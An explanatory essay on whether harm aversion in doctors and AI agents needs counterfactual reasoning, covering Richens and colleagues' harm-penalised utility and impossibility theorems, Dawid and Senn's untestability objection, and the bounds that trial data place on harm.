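# Whether harm aversion needs untestable counterfactuals or can rest on what experiments measure

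## What do "interventional" and "counterfactual" mean, and what is harm aversion?

An agent, such as a doctor, a firm or a computer program, is harm-averse if it gives more weight to bad outcomes it causes than to equally bad outcomes it doesn't cause. The medical maxim "first, do no harm" expresses a strong form of harm aversion. But saying that an agent caused a bad outcome usually means that things would have gone better if the agent had acted differently. Statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can know that and whether a decision should depend on it.

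In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover on their own. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. Survival is 80% either way, so a doctor who looks only at survival has no reason to prefer one to the other. Richens and colleagues think that doctors would nevertheless choose treatment 1, because it never kills a patient who would have lived untreated. They offer this as an intuition, which many readers will share, and cite no survey of doctors.

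We can see the difference by sorting the patients by what would happen to each of them both with and without treatment. The figures are shares of all patients.

| Treatment 1 | Lives if treated | Dies if treated | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives if untreated | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Dies if untreated | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| All | 80% | 20% | 100% |

| Treatment 2 | Lives if treated | Dies if treated | All |
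|---|---|---|---|
| Lives if untreated | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Dies if untreated | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| All | 80% | 20% | 100% |

Everyone who dies on treatment 1 would also have died without treatment. On treatment 2, 10% of all patients die but would have lived without treatment.

### Potential outcomes

Each cell inside these tables groups patients by a pair of potential outcomes. A potential outcome, written Y(a), is the outcome an individual would have under action a. Here Y(0) is the patient's outcome without treatment, Y(1) the outcome on treatment 1 and Y(2) the outcome on treatment 2, with 1 for survival and 0 for death. An individual's response type is their full set of potential outcomes. For example, the patients in the top row who die on treatment 2 have the response type "survives only if untreated".

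Nobody ever observes a whole response type, because a patient either gets a treatment or does not. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, a survey of the main frameworks, follow the statistician Paul Holland in calling this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A randomised trial avoids the problem for averages. Researchers assign the treatment at random, and the survival rate in each group then estimates the rate the whole population would have under the same action.

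Those rates are the margins of the tables, the entries marked "All". The four cells inside give the joint distribution of potential outcomes, which is how often each combination of outcomes under different actions occurs in the same individuals. A trial measures the margins, but these don't determine the four cells. With margins of 50% and 80%, one can change the top right-hand cell, recalculate the other three by subtraction, and still have a table that fits the trial. The two treatments have the same margins, so a trial cannot distinguish them.

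An interventional quantity is one that can be computed from the outcome distributions under each action taken separately, which an ideal randomised trial estimates. The survival rate on treatment 2 is interventional, and so is its gain of 30 percentage points over no treatment. The share of patients who die on treatment 2 but would have lived without it is counterfactual, because it depends on the same patient's outcomes under two actions, only one of which can happen.

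Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, call a causal question interventional if the margins suffice to answer it, and counterfactual if the answer also depends on the interior or on one particular person's unseen outcome. In one of their examples, there are two groups of patients, and in each group 40% survive untreated and 60% survive treated. In the first group the treatment saves 20% and kills nobody, while in the second it saves 50% and kills 30% who would have lived without it. The average effect is 20 percentage points in both groups. Wu and Wang also point out that even someone who knew the full joint distribution would not know a particular patient's response type.

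Interventional and counterfactual questions can have different answers even in ordinary settings. Wang and colleagues borrow a case in which someone offers you $10,000 if you correctly predict a coin flip. You guess heads and lose. The interventional effect of guessing heads rather than tails is zero, since either guess wins half the time. The counterfactual effect, given that you guessed heads and lost, is $10,000, because tails would have won. Both are correct, but the counterfactual effect describes what the guess cost you on this occasion, so only the interventional effect is useful to someone who has yet to guess.

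### Structural causal models and the three levels

Filling in the interior of a table takes more than trial results, and the usual tool is a structural causal model, a set of equations and background noise that determine every variable in the system. The noise stands for everything about an individual that the equations do not otherwise include. To represent an action, we replace the equation for the treatment with a fixed value and leave the other equations alone. We can then run the same individual, meaning the same noise, through the equations under several actions to get that individual's potential outcome under each one.

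For the two treatments, Richens and colleagues use three background factors:

- Half of the patients are robust and recover without treatment.
- 40% are resistant to treatment 1.
- 20% are allergic to treatment 2.

Untreated patients live if they are robust. Patients on treatment 1 live if they are robust or not resistant, so no robust patient dies on it, and the top right-hand cell of its table is empty. Patients on treatment 2 live if they are not allergic. The 10% is the share of patients who are both robust and allergic (0.5 × 0.2).

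That multiplication assumes that the three factors are independent. Suppose instead that the allergy occurs only in patients who would have died of the disease anyway. Treatment 2 would still cure 80% and kill 20%, but its table would be identical to treatment 1's, and nobody who would otherwise have lived would die on it. How much harm treatment 2 does therefore depends on the model's assumption about the noise, which the verbal description does not include.

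The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, called association, intervention and counterfactual. Pearl (2018), *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, describes association as seeing, which answers "What is?", and intervention as doing, which answers "What if?". The typical counterfactual question is "What if I had acted differently?". *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the upper two levels with aspirin. Whether an aspirin will cure my headache is a question about intervention, and whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache is a counterfactual one.

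They also work through a model of a drug that looks very different at each level. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to the disease. Doctors prescribe the drug mainly for high blood pressure, which in this population only resistant patients have. At the level of association, the drug looks excellent, as 74% of the patients who take it survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. At the level of intervention, it looks harmful, as 25% would survive if everybody took it and 40% if nobody did. The drug's users did well because most of them were already resistant. At the counterfactual level, the model implies that about 2% of the patients who died without the drug would have lived had they taken it. No trial could check that last figure directly, because patients who have died untreated cannot then be given the drug.

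Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from one level almost never settle questions at a higher one. A randomised trial provides data about interventions, so even a very large one generally leaves counterfactual questions open. They also hold that if some structural causal model describes the domain, the counterfactual level exists, whether or not anyone can find out which model it is. They cite the statistician Philip Dawid as doubting that the counterfactual level has any meaning. Dawid has built a rival framework that, as Wang and colleagues describe it, handles causal reasoning without referring to anything unobservable.

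### Harm as a comparison with a default

The best-known philosophical theory of harm, the counterfactual comparative account, is counterfactual in this sense. On this account, an action harms a person if and only if that person would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it. It benefits the person if they would have been worse off. Feinberg (1986), in *Wrongful Life and the Counterfactual Element in Harming*, defended a version that Rabenberg, in *Harm*, describes as influential. Feinberg was writing about lawsuits in which a child claims that being born was itself an injury. Klocksiem (2012), in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, later addressed five objections to the account, including that it makes it hard to see how we could harm someone while benefiting them.

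The phrase "had the agent not performed it" doesn't specify what the agent would have done instead. If Alice does not give Bob a set of golf clubs, he is worse off than if she had, but it would be odd to say that she harmed him. Richens and colleagues therefore always measure harm against a default action. Alice owes Bob nothing, so the default is that she keeps the clubs, and keeping them does no harm. If she were a clerk in a golf shop and Bob had already paid, the default would be to hand them over, so keeping them would harm him.

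The choice of default can change the verdict on the same death. Take a patient who gets no treatment and dies. If a doctor withheld treatment 1 against clinical guidelines, the natural default is treatment 1. That treatment would have saved 60% of the patients who die untreated, so the expected harm of the doctor's omission is 0.6 of a life. If a passer-by with no duty of care did nothing, the default is to do nothing, and the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues give no general method for choosing a default. They leave the choice to whoever is assessing the harm, much as the designers of a trial choose their control group. This is reasonable, but it means that a figure for harm is meaningless without a stated default, and that people who disagree about the ethics of a case may choose different defaults.

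Backup causes are also a problem for the plain account. If Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have, he is no worse off than he would otherwise have been, so on the plain account Alice did no harm, which seems wrong. Richens and colleagues answer with a refined measure that follows only some causal paths. It compares Bob's position with one in which Alice does not rob him and Eve's actual behavior is held fixed, so she does not rob him either. Treatment 2 has a similar structure, although they do not discuss it in these terms. The allergy kills 20% of patients, but half of those would have died of the disease anyway, and the plain measure counts only the other half as harmed.

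The plain measure is the one that matters for most of the debate. Write a for the action taken, ā for the default action, x for the context (the patient's medical history, for example), y for the outcome that occurred, and U for the utility of the person affected. When there are finitely many possible outcomes y′, the counterfactual harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)},

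where the sum runs over all y′. In words, one takes each outcome the same individual might have had under the default, works out how much better it would have been than what happened, and averages those losses by their probability in the light of what happened. The "max" puts a zero wherever the default would have been no better. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

Survival is worth 1, death is worth 0, and no treatment is the default. Wu and Wang set out Pearl's procedure for computing a counterfactual, which is to infer the unobserved factors (the noise) from the evidence, change the action, and compute the new outcome. If a patient dies on treatment 2, the death shows that the patient was allergic. It doesn't show whether the patient was robust, because the two factors are independent in the model. The chance that this patient would have lived untreated is therefore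 still 50%, and the harm is 0.5. If the patient survives, the harm is zero. The expected harm before treatment is therefore 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which agrees with the table. A patient who dies on treatment 1 cannot have been robust and would have died anyway, so the harm of treatment 1 is zero in every case.

### What a harm-averse agent maximises

Richens and colleagues prove that harm and benefit fit together in a simple way:

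gain in expected utility = expected benefit − expected harm,

where the gain is relative to the default action. The proof is short. For any single individual the action makes a difference of some amount d, positive or negative. Benefit picks up d when it is positive, harm picks up its size when it is negative, and benefit minus harm is d in both cases. Averaging over individuals gives the result. For treatment 1 the gain is 0.3 − 0 = 0.3, and for treatment 2 it is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The identity holds for damaging treatments as well. In the drug model of Bareinboim and colleagues, 7.5% of patients live only if they take the drug and 22.5% live only if they do not, and the difference is the 15-point loss in survival.

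The left-hand side of the identity is interventional, whereas benefit and harm taken separately are counterfactual. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent to harm in the sense that extra harm does not change how it ranks an action if the action also brings exactly as much extra benefit.

To make an agent mind, Richens and colleagues replace its utility with a harm-penalised utility,

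V(a, x, y) = U(a, x, y) − λ × h(a, x, y),

which is ordinary utility minus a weight, lambda, times counterfactual harm. With λ at zero the agent is indifferent to harm, and with a negative λ it would seek harm out. With a positive λ it is harm-averse, and it accepts one more unit of expected harm only in return for at least 1 + λ more units of expected benefit.

Treatment 1 scores 0.8 whatever λ is, and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so an agent with any positive λ chooses treatment 1. If only treatment 2 is available, the alternative is doing nothing, which scores 0.5. The agent then treats the patient as long as λ is below 3. An agent with a λ of 5 would withhold the treatment and let half of the patients die instead of a fifth. The penalty can therefore do more than break ties, and to compute it the agent needs a figure for harm that depends on the interior of the table.

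Richens and colleagues, Judea Pearl and Scott Mueller, and Kosuke Imai and his co-authors argue that harm aversion requires comparing what happened to a person with what would have happened to the same person otherwise. Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn, and Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud, reply that no experiment can reveal this comparison and that decisions should rest on the probabilities of outcomes under each action.

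## Why can no objective built on outcome statistics track counterfactual harm?

Two treatments can have the same survival rates and do different amounts of harm. Richens and colleagues build on this to prove three theorems about agents in general, and conclude that an agent that learns only from outcomes cannot reliably avoid doing harm. The core of the proof is short and hard to dispute, but its definitions support a weaker conclusion about real agents.

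### Strictly harmful actions and three theorems

Standard machine learning algorithms maximise a factual objective, a score J(a, x, y) that depends only on the action a, the context x and the outcome y that occurs. The agent chooses the action with the highest average score, weighting each outcome by its probability under that action. Expected utility and the usual costs and rewards are factual objectives. The harm-penalised utility is not, because its penalty also depends on a structural causal model. Koch and Imai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, find that utilities of this kind reduce to standard ones only under an additional axiom of rational choice.

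People can reasonably differ about λ, the weight on harm. Richens and colleagues therefore define a kind of action that no harm-averse agent would choose, whatever its λ. Action a is strictly harmful if there is another action a′ with

E[U | a′, x] ≥ E[U | a, x] and E[h | a′, x] < E[h | a, x].

An action is strictly harmful if some alternative is at least as good on average and does less harm. Treatment 2 is strictly harmful because treatment 1 saves as many patients and harms none. A policy is strictly harmful if it gives any positive probability to a strictly harmful action, and an objective is strictly harmful if any policy that maximises it is. An objective that ranks a harmless and a harmful action equally is therefore strictly harmful, even if the agent chooses the harmless one.

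The theorems concern agents whose surroundings change. An outcome shift is a change in the background noise that affects the outcome, in the equation that turns action, context and noise into an outcome, or in both. For example, a hospital would undergo one if it started admitting a different mix of patients. An outcome shift may change the survival rates, but it can also change which patients survive under which action while leaving every rate the same.

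A further condition, outcome dependence, requires that for any two of these actions, the best outcome under either one is better for the user than the worst outcome under the other. In the medical case, this only rules out patients who would rather die treated than live untreated, or die untreated than live treated. Without a condition like this, an agent could rank the actions without learning anything about their effects.

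The theorems are as follows, with the paper's numbering.

- Theorem 2: the harm-penalised utility with any positive λ is not strictly harmful in any environment.
- Theorem 3: if the user's utility is outcome dependent for the default action and one other action, there is an outcome shift after which expected utility is strictly harmful.
- Theorem 4: if the user's utility is outcome dependent for the default action and two other actions, then for every factual objective there is an outcome shift after which that objective is strictly harmful.

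Theorem 2 holds because if a′ has at least as much expected utility as a and less expected harm, then a′ has a higher harm-penalised utility for any positive λ, so a cannot maximise it.

Theorem 4 also covers objectives that people design with harm in mind, such as one that scores a death on treatment 2 worse than a death on treatment 1. Richens and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that manages a patient's health and learns from clinicians who penalise decisions that are harmful compared with standard treatment rules. The assistant appears safe, and its developers deploy it at scale. Theorem 4 implies that some change in conditions would make its best policy needlessly harmful, even if the developers fully retrained it in the new conditions.

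### Swapping the treatments

The two treatments show why this happens. Suppose a doctor must give one or the other, and harm is still measured against no treatment. In the original world, treatment 2 kills allergic patients. In a swapped world, the drugs have exchanged mechanisms, so treatment 1 kills the allergic patients and treatment 2 merely fails to help some of the others.

| | Original world | Swapped world |
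|---|---|---|
| Survival without treatment | 50% | 50% |
| Survival on treatment 1 | 80% | 80% |
| Survival on treatment 2 | 80% | 80% |
| Expected harm of treatment 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Expected harm of treatment 2 | 0.1 | 0 |

A trial of any size would give the same survival rates in both worlds. A treatment's average score depends only on J and those rates, so it is also the same in both. If treatment 1 has the higher average score, the agent does needless harm in the swapped world, and if treatment 2 does, the agent does needless harm in the original one. If the scores are equal, the agent may choose either treatment, and J is strictly harmful in both worlds. A penalty for deaths on treatment 2 works well in the original world, but in the swapped world it leads the agent to choose treatment 1, which is the drug that kills there.

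The same argument applies to any objective computed from the outcome distributions, including some that are not averages of J. Penalising variance doesn't help, for example, because the swap leaves the variance of the outcome unchanged. Some objectives that explicitly depend on unseen outcomes fail too. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) considers losses that depend on all of a person's potential outcomes. Under the standard assumptions that a randomised trial satisfies, the data determine the expected loss if and only if the loss is additive, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each depend on the decision and only one potential outcome. An additive loss has the same expected value in both worlds, so it can't distinguish them.

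Hospital records would reveal the swap in this case, because an allergic death looks different from a death from the disease, but they wouldn't in every case. Suppose that both drugs cure 80% of patients and kill 20% through an allergic reaction. One drug causes the reaction only in patients who would have died of the disease anyway, while the other causes it equally often in patients who would have recovered untreated and those who would have died. If the drugs exchange these properties, the records stay the same, including the causes of death, but an expected harm of 0.1 moves from one drug to the other. More detail about how patients died doesn't help, because harm depends on whether they would have lived untreated. More detail about patients before treatment can help. For example, if a test identified those who would recover untreated, researchers could then count in a trial how many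 of them each drug kills, which would distinguish the two situations.

The harmless treatment has a harm-penalised utility of 0.8 and the harmful one 0.8 − 0.1λ, so a harm-averse agent that chooses the harmful one loses 0.1λ by its own standard. With λ at 1, that is equivalent to losing another ten patients in every hundred. An agent that always gives the same treatment loses nothing in one world and 0.1λ in the other. An agent that tosses a fair coin for each patient loses 0.05λ in both worlds. If the doctor has to use one of the two treatments, no policy based on the trial has a smaller worst-case loss, because favouring either treatment increases the loss in the world where that treatment kills.

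The coin toss is only a hedge, and it is strictly harmful in both worlds because half of the patients get the harmful drug. Choosing a policy for its worst-case loss also departs from classical decision theory, which maximises an expected value. *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023) makes this point about a similar proposal.

### The general construction

To cover other actions and utilities, Richens and colleagues start from a model in which the outcome under each action has its own independent noise, so each patient's outcomes under different actions are drawn separately. Such a model can reproduce any outcome distributions. The proof then puts all the probability for each action on that action's best and worst outcomes, which leaves only two outcomes per action to consider.

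The next step is to make the outcome under one action depend on the outcome under the default, by an amount φ (phi). For a treatment with 80% survival, against 50% without it, the joint distribution of potential outcomes becomes:

| | Lives if treated | Dies if treated | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives if untreated | 0.4 + φ | 0.1 − φ | 0.5 |
| Dies if untreated | 0.4 − φ | 0.1 + φ | 0.5 |
| All | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |

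Every row and every column contains one +φ and one −φ, so changing φ leaves the totals the same. The expected harm is the top right-hand cell, 0.1 − φ. When φ is 0, the table is the one for treatment 2. When φ is 0.1, it is the table for treatment 1, and the harm is zero. When φ is −0.1, the harm is 0.2, and everyone who dies on the treatment would have lived without it. φ can't go above 0.1 or below −0.1, because some cell would then be negative.

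Lemma 2 of the paper generalises this. Given outcome dependence, one can construct three environments with the same outcome distribution under every action and the same harm for every action but one, whose harm is different in each. (The printed proof has a sign the wrong way round. A positive φ reduces harm, as the table shows, so two of the environments swap labels and the lemma stands.)

Theorem 3 needs only one of these environments. The default action never does harm, because it is compared with itself. Outcome dependence means the utilities of the default and some other action overlap. One can therefore choose outcome probabilities that give both actions the same expected utility while the other action does some harm. An agent that maximises expected utility is then indifferent between a harmless action and a harmful one.

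The proof of Theorem 4 gives the same expected utility to the default and to two other actions, a₁ and a₂. If a₁ and a₂ also do equal harm, one can use φ to raise the harm of a₁ in one environment and lower it in another without changing any outcome distribution. The agent should choose a₂ in the first environment and a₁ in the second, but J ranks them the same way in both. If a₁ initially does more harm than a₂, the proof replaces it with a lottery between a₁ and the default, with odds set so that the lottery does exactly as much harm as a₂. The expected utility is unchanged, and the same argument applies.

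Harm is one example of the gap between interventional and counterfactual questions, and knowing which variables affect which does not close it. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) proves that the causal graph, the diagram of those influences, constrains counterfactual probabilities but does not determine them. Determining them requires assumptions about the equations that relate the variables. The original and swapped worlds have the same graph, in which the treatment and the patient's background factors both affect survival.

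### The critics' version of the same table

The objection that nobody can observe counterfactual harm starts from almost the same table, in which a trial leaves one number free. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this number a slack variable and write it ξ (xi). The probability of harm is then

(ξ − τ) / 2,

where τ (tau) is the average effect of the treatment. It follows from their formulas that ξ is the share of patients to whom the treatment makes a difference, for better or worse. Both treatments have a τ of 0.3. Treatment 1 has a ξ of 0.3, because it saves 30% of patients and kills nobody who would have lived. Treatment 2 has a ξ of 0.5, because it saves 40% and kills 10%.

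If we set this formula equal to the harm in the previous table, we get ξ = 0.5 − 2φ. So the number that Richens and colleagues vary to prove their theorem is, on a different scale, the one that Dawid and Senn say no trial can reveal. Sarvet and Stensrud likewise write that harm depends on a parameter "completely uninformed by the observed data" once the trial has set its limits.

The impossibility theorem and the untestability objection rest on the same construction, and the two sides agree about the mathematics. Richens and colleagues infer that a safe agent needs a causal model in addition to outcome statistics. Dawid and Senn infer that doctors should ignore this kind of harm, because doctors cannot learn a patient's response type before or after treatment. The theorem cannot settle this disagreement, because its definition of a strictly harmful action already assumes that counterfactual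 harm matters. Dawid and Senn's rule is to choose the treatment with the best chance of recovery given what is known about the patient. By that rule, treatments 1 and 2 are equally good, so an agent that is indifferent between them is making no mistake.

### How far the theorems reach

Readers who think that counterfactual harm matters may still ask how serious the problem is for factual objectives. Richens and colleagues write that agents with such objectives "are guaranteed to pursue harmful policies" after certain shifts. The limits below follow from the paper's definitions, although the paper itself does not draw most of these conclusions.

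An action is strictly harmful only if another action has at least as much expected utility, so an action that uniquely maximises expected utility is never strictly harmful. Theorem 3 therefore depends on exact ties in expected utility, which would be rare with real survival rates. In the tie that the proof constructs, an agent could also avoid the harm by always breaking ties in favour of the default.

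The problem is more serious for agents that would give up some utility to avoid harm. Suppose that treatment 2 saves 81% of patients instead of 80%. In the original world it kills the other 19%, half of whom would have lived, so its expected harm is 0.095. Treatment 2 is no longer strictly harmful, since treatment 1 saves fewer patients. But an agent with a λ of 1 gives treatment 1 a score of 0.8 and treatment 2 a score of 0.715, so it should choose treatment 1. In the swapped world the scores are 0.7 and 0.81, and it should choose treatment 2. The survival rates are again the same in both worlds, so maximizing a factual objective can't lead to the right choice in both. This version of the result is a better argument for the paper's conclusion than Theorem 3, because it doesn't need a tie and holds for any λ above about 0.11.

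Theorem 4 also has a gap. The objective "always take the default" scores 1 for the default action and 0 for anything else. It is factual because it depends only on the action, and it is never strictly harmful because the default does zero harm in every environment and no action can do less. As worded, the theorem rules out any such objective. The proof avoids the contradiction by letting the agent choose only between a₂ and either a₁ or the lottery, so the default is never available as an option by itself. The theorem therefore needs the assumption that the agent cannot simply choose the default, as when a doctor must use one of the two treatments.

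This exception is of little help to anyone who wants a useful agent. In both worlds, an agent that never treats anyone scores 0.3 less than one that gives the harmless treatment. In the worst case, never treating is better than always giving the same treatment only if λ is above 3, and better than tossing the coin only if λ is above 6.

Theorem 4 also allows a good factual objective for a particular environment. If we know the causal model, we can calculate the harm for every combination of action, context and outcome and write the results into J. In the original world, a survivor scores 1, a death on treatment 1 scores 0, and a death on treatment 2 scores −0.5λ, because a patient who dies on treatment 2 had a 50% chance of living untreated. These scores give each treatment exactly its harm-penalised utility. In the swapped world, the scores for the two kinds of death would have to be swapped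 too. Every environment therefore has a factual objective that avoids strict harm, but no single one avoids it in all environments. The harm-penalised utility does so only because it produces a new set of scores for each causal model.

The comparison between Theorems 2 and 4 is rather unfair. The harm-penalised agent succeeds after every shift because its theorem supplies it with the correct new model, while the factual agent gets only new data. If the harm-penalised agent also had to retrain on data, it would see the same survival rates after the swap as before. It would have no reason to revise its model, so it would still calculate that treatment 1 does no harm and would give patients the drug that kills. Knowledge of the mechanism protects the agent, and that knowledge has to come from somewhere other than outcome statistics.

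Richens and colleagues partly concede this in an appendix, where they write that the assumption of a known causal model is unlikely to hold in complex domains. They suggest that an agent without such a model could penalise an upper bound on harm instead. They note that simulations are an exception, because the noise is known and one can measure counterfactuals directly. They also point to deep learning systems that generate counterfactuals, for example in medical imaging, and to people, who reason about what would have happened without a perfect model of the world. This fairly answers the objection that counterfactual reasoning needs perfect knowledge, but it doesn't get around the swap, because a system with the wrong model of the two treatments would fit the outcome data just as well as one with the right model.

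Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, reach a similar result about what an outside observer can infer. They consider an AI system whose internal model correctly predicts the effects of each of its decisions in the training environment, and ask what an observer can infer about the harm the system expects to do. The observer can narrow this expected harm to a range but in general cannot determine it exactly, because models that predict all the same effects can still imply different amounts of harm. Two systems could behave identically throughout training even if one modelled the original world and the other the swapped one.

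Finally, the theorems prove that a damaging shift exists, but not how likely it is. Someone who trains an agent on clinicians' ratings might reasonably reply that drugs rarely exchange mechanisms. How rarely they do is an empirical question, and the answer will vary by application. Such a shift is still a concern because it would not show up in the survival rates that the developers monitor.

### The investment assistant

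The best-known factual approach to safety is risk aversion, and Richens and colleagues use a financial example to show that it is a different thing from harm aversion. Alice has invested $80 and expects a normally distributed return with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. She asks an AI assistant to manage the investment, and it finds three options:

- It can multiply the investment by any factor K from 0 to 20, which multiplies the return by K as well.
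- It can make a clever trade that adds $10 to the return, whatever the market does.
- It can cancel the investment and give Alice her $80 back.

The default is to leave the investment alone (K = 1). The assistant's choice depends on what it maximises.

| The assistant maximises | What it does |
|---|---|
| Expected return | Multiplies the investment by 20 |
| Expected return − λ × variance | Multiplies the investment if λ is below 0.003125, and otherwise cancels it |
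| Expected return − λ × expected harm | Multiplies the investment by 20 if λ is below about 11.9, and otherwise makes the clever trade |

The first assistant turns what would have been a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss. The second, which is risk-averse, never makes the clever trade at any λ, even though the trade is certain to leave Alice better off than she would have been. The arithmetic shows why. The variance of the return after the clever trade is 10,000, all of which comes from the market. With λ at 0.003, the penalty is therefore 30 and the trade is worth 110 − 30 = 80, exactly as much as cancelling. Multiplying the investment by 1.67 is worth slightly more, at 83. With a smaller λ it is better still to multiply, and with a λ above 0.003125 it is better to cancel. (Richens and colleagues write that this assistant will also reduce the investment, but by their own formulas K never falls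 below 1.6 before the assistant cancels.)

A penalty on variance applies equally to variance from the market and variance from the assistant, so it gives the assistant a reason to remove risks Alice chose to take. Cancelling has no variance, but it deprives Alice of anything she would have made above $80, an expected harm of about $51. The clever trade keeps all the variance and does no harm. The harm-averse assistant therefore never cancels and never lowers Alice's expected return.

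However, even with a λ of 10, a seemingly strong aversion to harm, the assistant takes a large risk by multiplying the investment by 20. Alice had a 16% chance of losing money anyway, and in that case she now loses 20 times as much. But the expected harm is only about $158, while her expected return rises by $1,900. Many investors would want some risk aversion as well.

The example separates the two attitudes clearly, but unlike in the medical case, anyone can look up what the untouched investment would have returned once the market has closed, and this difference matters for the theorem. *Efficient and Near-Optimal Online Portfolio Selection* (2022) describes the standard model of online portfolio selection, in which the trader learns the returns of all the assets after each round. Alice can calculate the harm of each decision afterwards. If the untouched investment would have lost $50 and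 the assistant had multiplied it by 20, she lost $1,000, and the harm was $950. Past prices also show how often each combination of outcomes occurs. If the recorded outcome includes the return on the untouched investment, harm aversion becomes an ordinary factual objective.

This only works if the assistant's trades don't affect prices. *Online Learning* (2018), a survey, lists this among the "possibly unrealistic" assumptions that most work on portfolio selection makes. It is safe enough for Alice's assistant, whose investment can reach at most $1,600. A large fund's trades move the market, so prices afterwards are not what they would have been without those trades.

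## What can data say about how much harm an action does?

A table's row and column totals limit the values its cells can take, so a trial can rule out some amounts of harm, though it usually can't identify the true amount. The width of the remaining range depends on the outcome rates and on what else researchers know or assume about the patients.

### The range a trial allows

Suppose a trial is so large that sampling error no longer matters. The patients whom a treatment harms belong both to the group that would live untreated and to the group that would die treated, so they cannot outnumber either group. And if fewer patients live with the treatment than without it, the treatment must have killed at least enough of them to account for the difference. So the probability of harm is

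at least max(0, P(Y(0) = 1) − P(Y(1) = 1)) and at most min(P(Y(0) = 1), P(Y(1) = 0)).

Tighter limits would require more information, because at either limit one can still fill in the rest of the table without negative entries.

For treatments 1 and 2, the limits are 0 and 0.2, the same range that varying φ produced. Dawid and Senn use an example in which 49% of patients recover with treatment and 21% without it, so harm lies between 0 and 0.21. At the extremes, the treatment either helps 28% of patients and harms none, or helps 49% and harms the 21% who would have recovered without it.

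A range is sometimes enough to settle a decision. If treatment 2 is the only one available, its harm-penalised utility is at least 0.8 − 0.2λ, and doing nothing scores 0.5. An agent with a λ below 1.5 should treat the patient wherever in the range the harm lies. With a larger λ, the agent may not be able to decide from the trial alone.

Dawid and Senn express the same limits through their free parameter ξ, the share of patients to whom the treatment makes a difference. They show that a trial confines it to

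|τ| ≤ ξ ≤ 1 − |ρ|,

where τ is the average effect and ρ (rho) is the sum of the two recovery rates minus 1, a measure of how common recovery is. In their example τ is 0.28 and ρ is −0.3, so ξ can be anything from 0.28 to 0.7. Since harm is (ξ − τ)/2, the width of its range is (1 − |τ| − |ρ|)/2. A little algebra shows that this is simply the smallest of four numbers: the probabilities of recovering and of not recovering, with and without treatment.

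So the range narrows to a single value only if one of those four probabilities is zero, meaning that some outcome is certain under some action. If a disease kills everyone who goes untreated, for example, no treatment can kill a patient who would have lived. Dawid and Senn call such certainty "a most unusual state of affairs". The range can still be narrow when an outcome is rare. If 2% of untreated patients die and 1% of treated ones do, the treatment harms at most 1% of patients. In a population of a million, though, it could have killed anywhere from zero to 10,000 people.

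### Narrowing the range

Researchers can narrow the range by measuring something about patients before treatment. Suppose a blood test is 95% accurate at identifying robust patients, who would recover on their own, and the trial reports results separately for patients who test positive and those who test negative. Applying the same limits within each group gives the following figures for the two treatments in the original world.

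| | Test positive | Test negative | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Survival without treatment | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| Survival on treatment 1 | 98% | 62% | 80% |
| Survival on treatment 2 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Harm of treatment 1 | 0–2% | 0–5% | 0–3.5% |
| Harm of treatment 2 | 15–20% | 0–5% | 7.5–12.5% |

The two ranges in the last column don't overlap, so this trial would prove, without any assumption about the noise, that treatment 2 does more harm. Dawid and Senn show that such information can narrow the range for a new patient even if nobody has tested that patient. A test narrows the range if it separates patients the treatment helps on average from those it hurts on average, or if ρ is positive in one group and negative in another.

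But a doctor can make better use of the test by giving treatment 1 to patients who test positive and treatment 2 to patients who test negative, since each group does best on that treatment. This raises overall survival to 89% and keeps harm within 0–3.5%, and the doctor needs only survival rates to work it out. Dawid and Senn add that measurements of this kind narrow the range of possible harm to a single value only if, within every group, some outcome is certain under some action. A doctor who knows the patient's group can then predict one of the outcomes perfectly, and the choice of treatment is trivial.

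Assumptions can narrow the range to a single value where measurements don't. The usual assumption is monotonicity, that the action never hurts anyone. Under monotonicity, the share of patients whom a treatment rescues equals the rise in survival, so a trial measures benefit exactly. But monotonicity can't be used to measure harm, because it assumes that there is none. Data can refute monotonicity but can't confirm it. It is false if any group does worse with the treatment than without it, as patients who test positive do with treatment 2. But a drug can improve survival in every group that researchers look at and still kill some people who would have lived without it. The opposite assumption, that an action never helps anyone, is plausible for a poison, and it makes harm equal to the fall in survival.

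One could also assume that a patient's outcomes with and without treatment are statistically independent, which Richens and colleagues describe as the standard assumption in clinical trials. This assumption gives a harm of 0.1 for both treatments, which is correct only for treatment 2.

### Adding records of what patients choose

Ordinary medical records can narrow the range too, even though records of who chose a treatment and how they fared are usually a poor guide to its effects. In 2000 Jin Tian and Judea Pearl published limits calculated from such records together with trial results. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, credit them with the first tight formulas for counterfactual probabilities of this kind.

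Dawid and Senn explain why the combination works. Each patient has a preference before anyone assigns a treatment, and that preference may reflect how ill they are. The records show how patients fare when they get what they want, and the trial shows how all patients fare under each treatment. Subtraction then shows how patients fare when they get what they don't want. In the same trial, 49% recover if treated and 21% if not. Suppose that outside the trial 70 patients in every 100 choose treatment, of whom 20 recover, and 30 decline it, of whom 10 recover.

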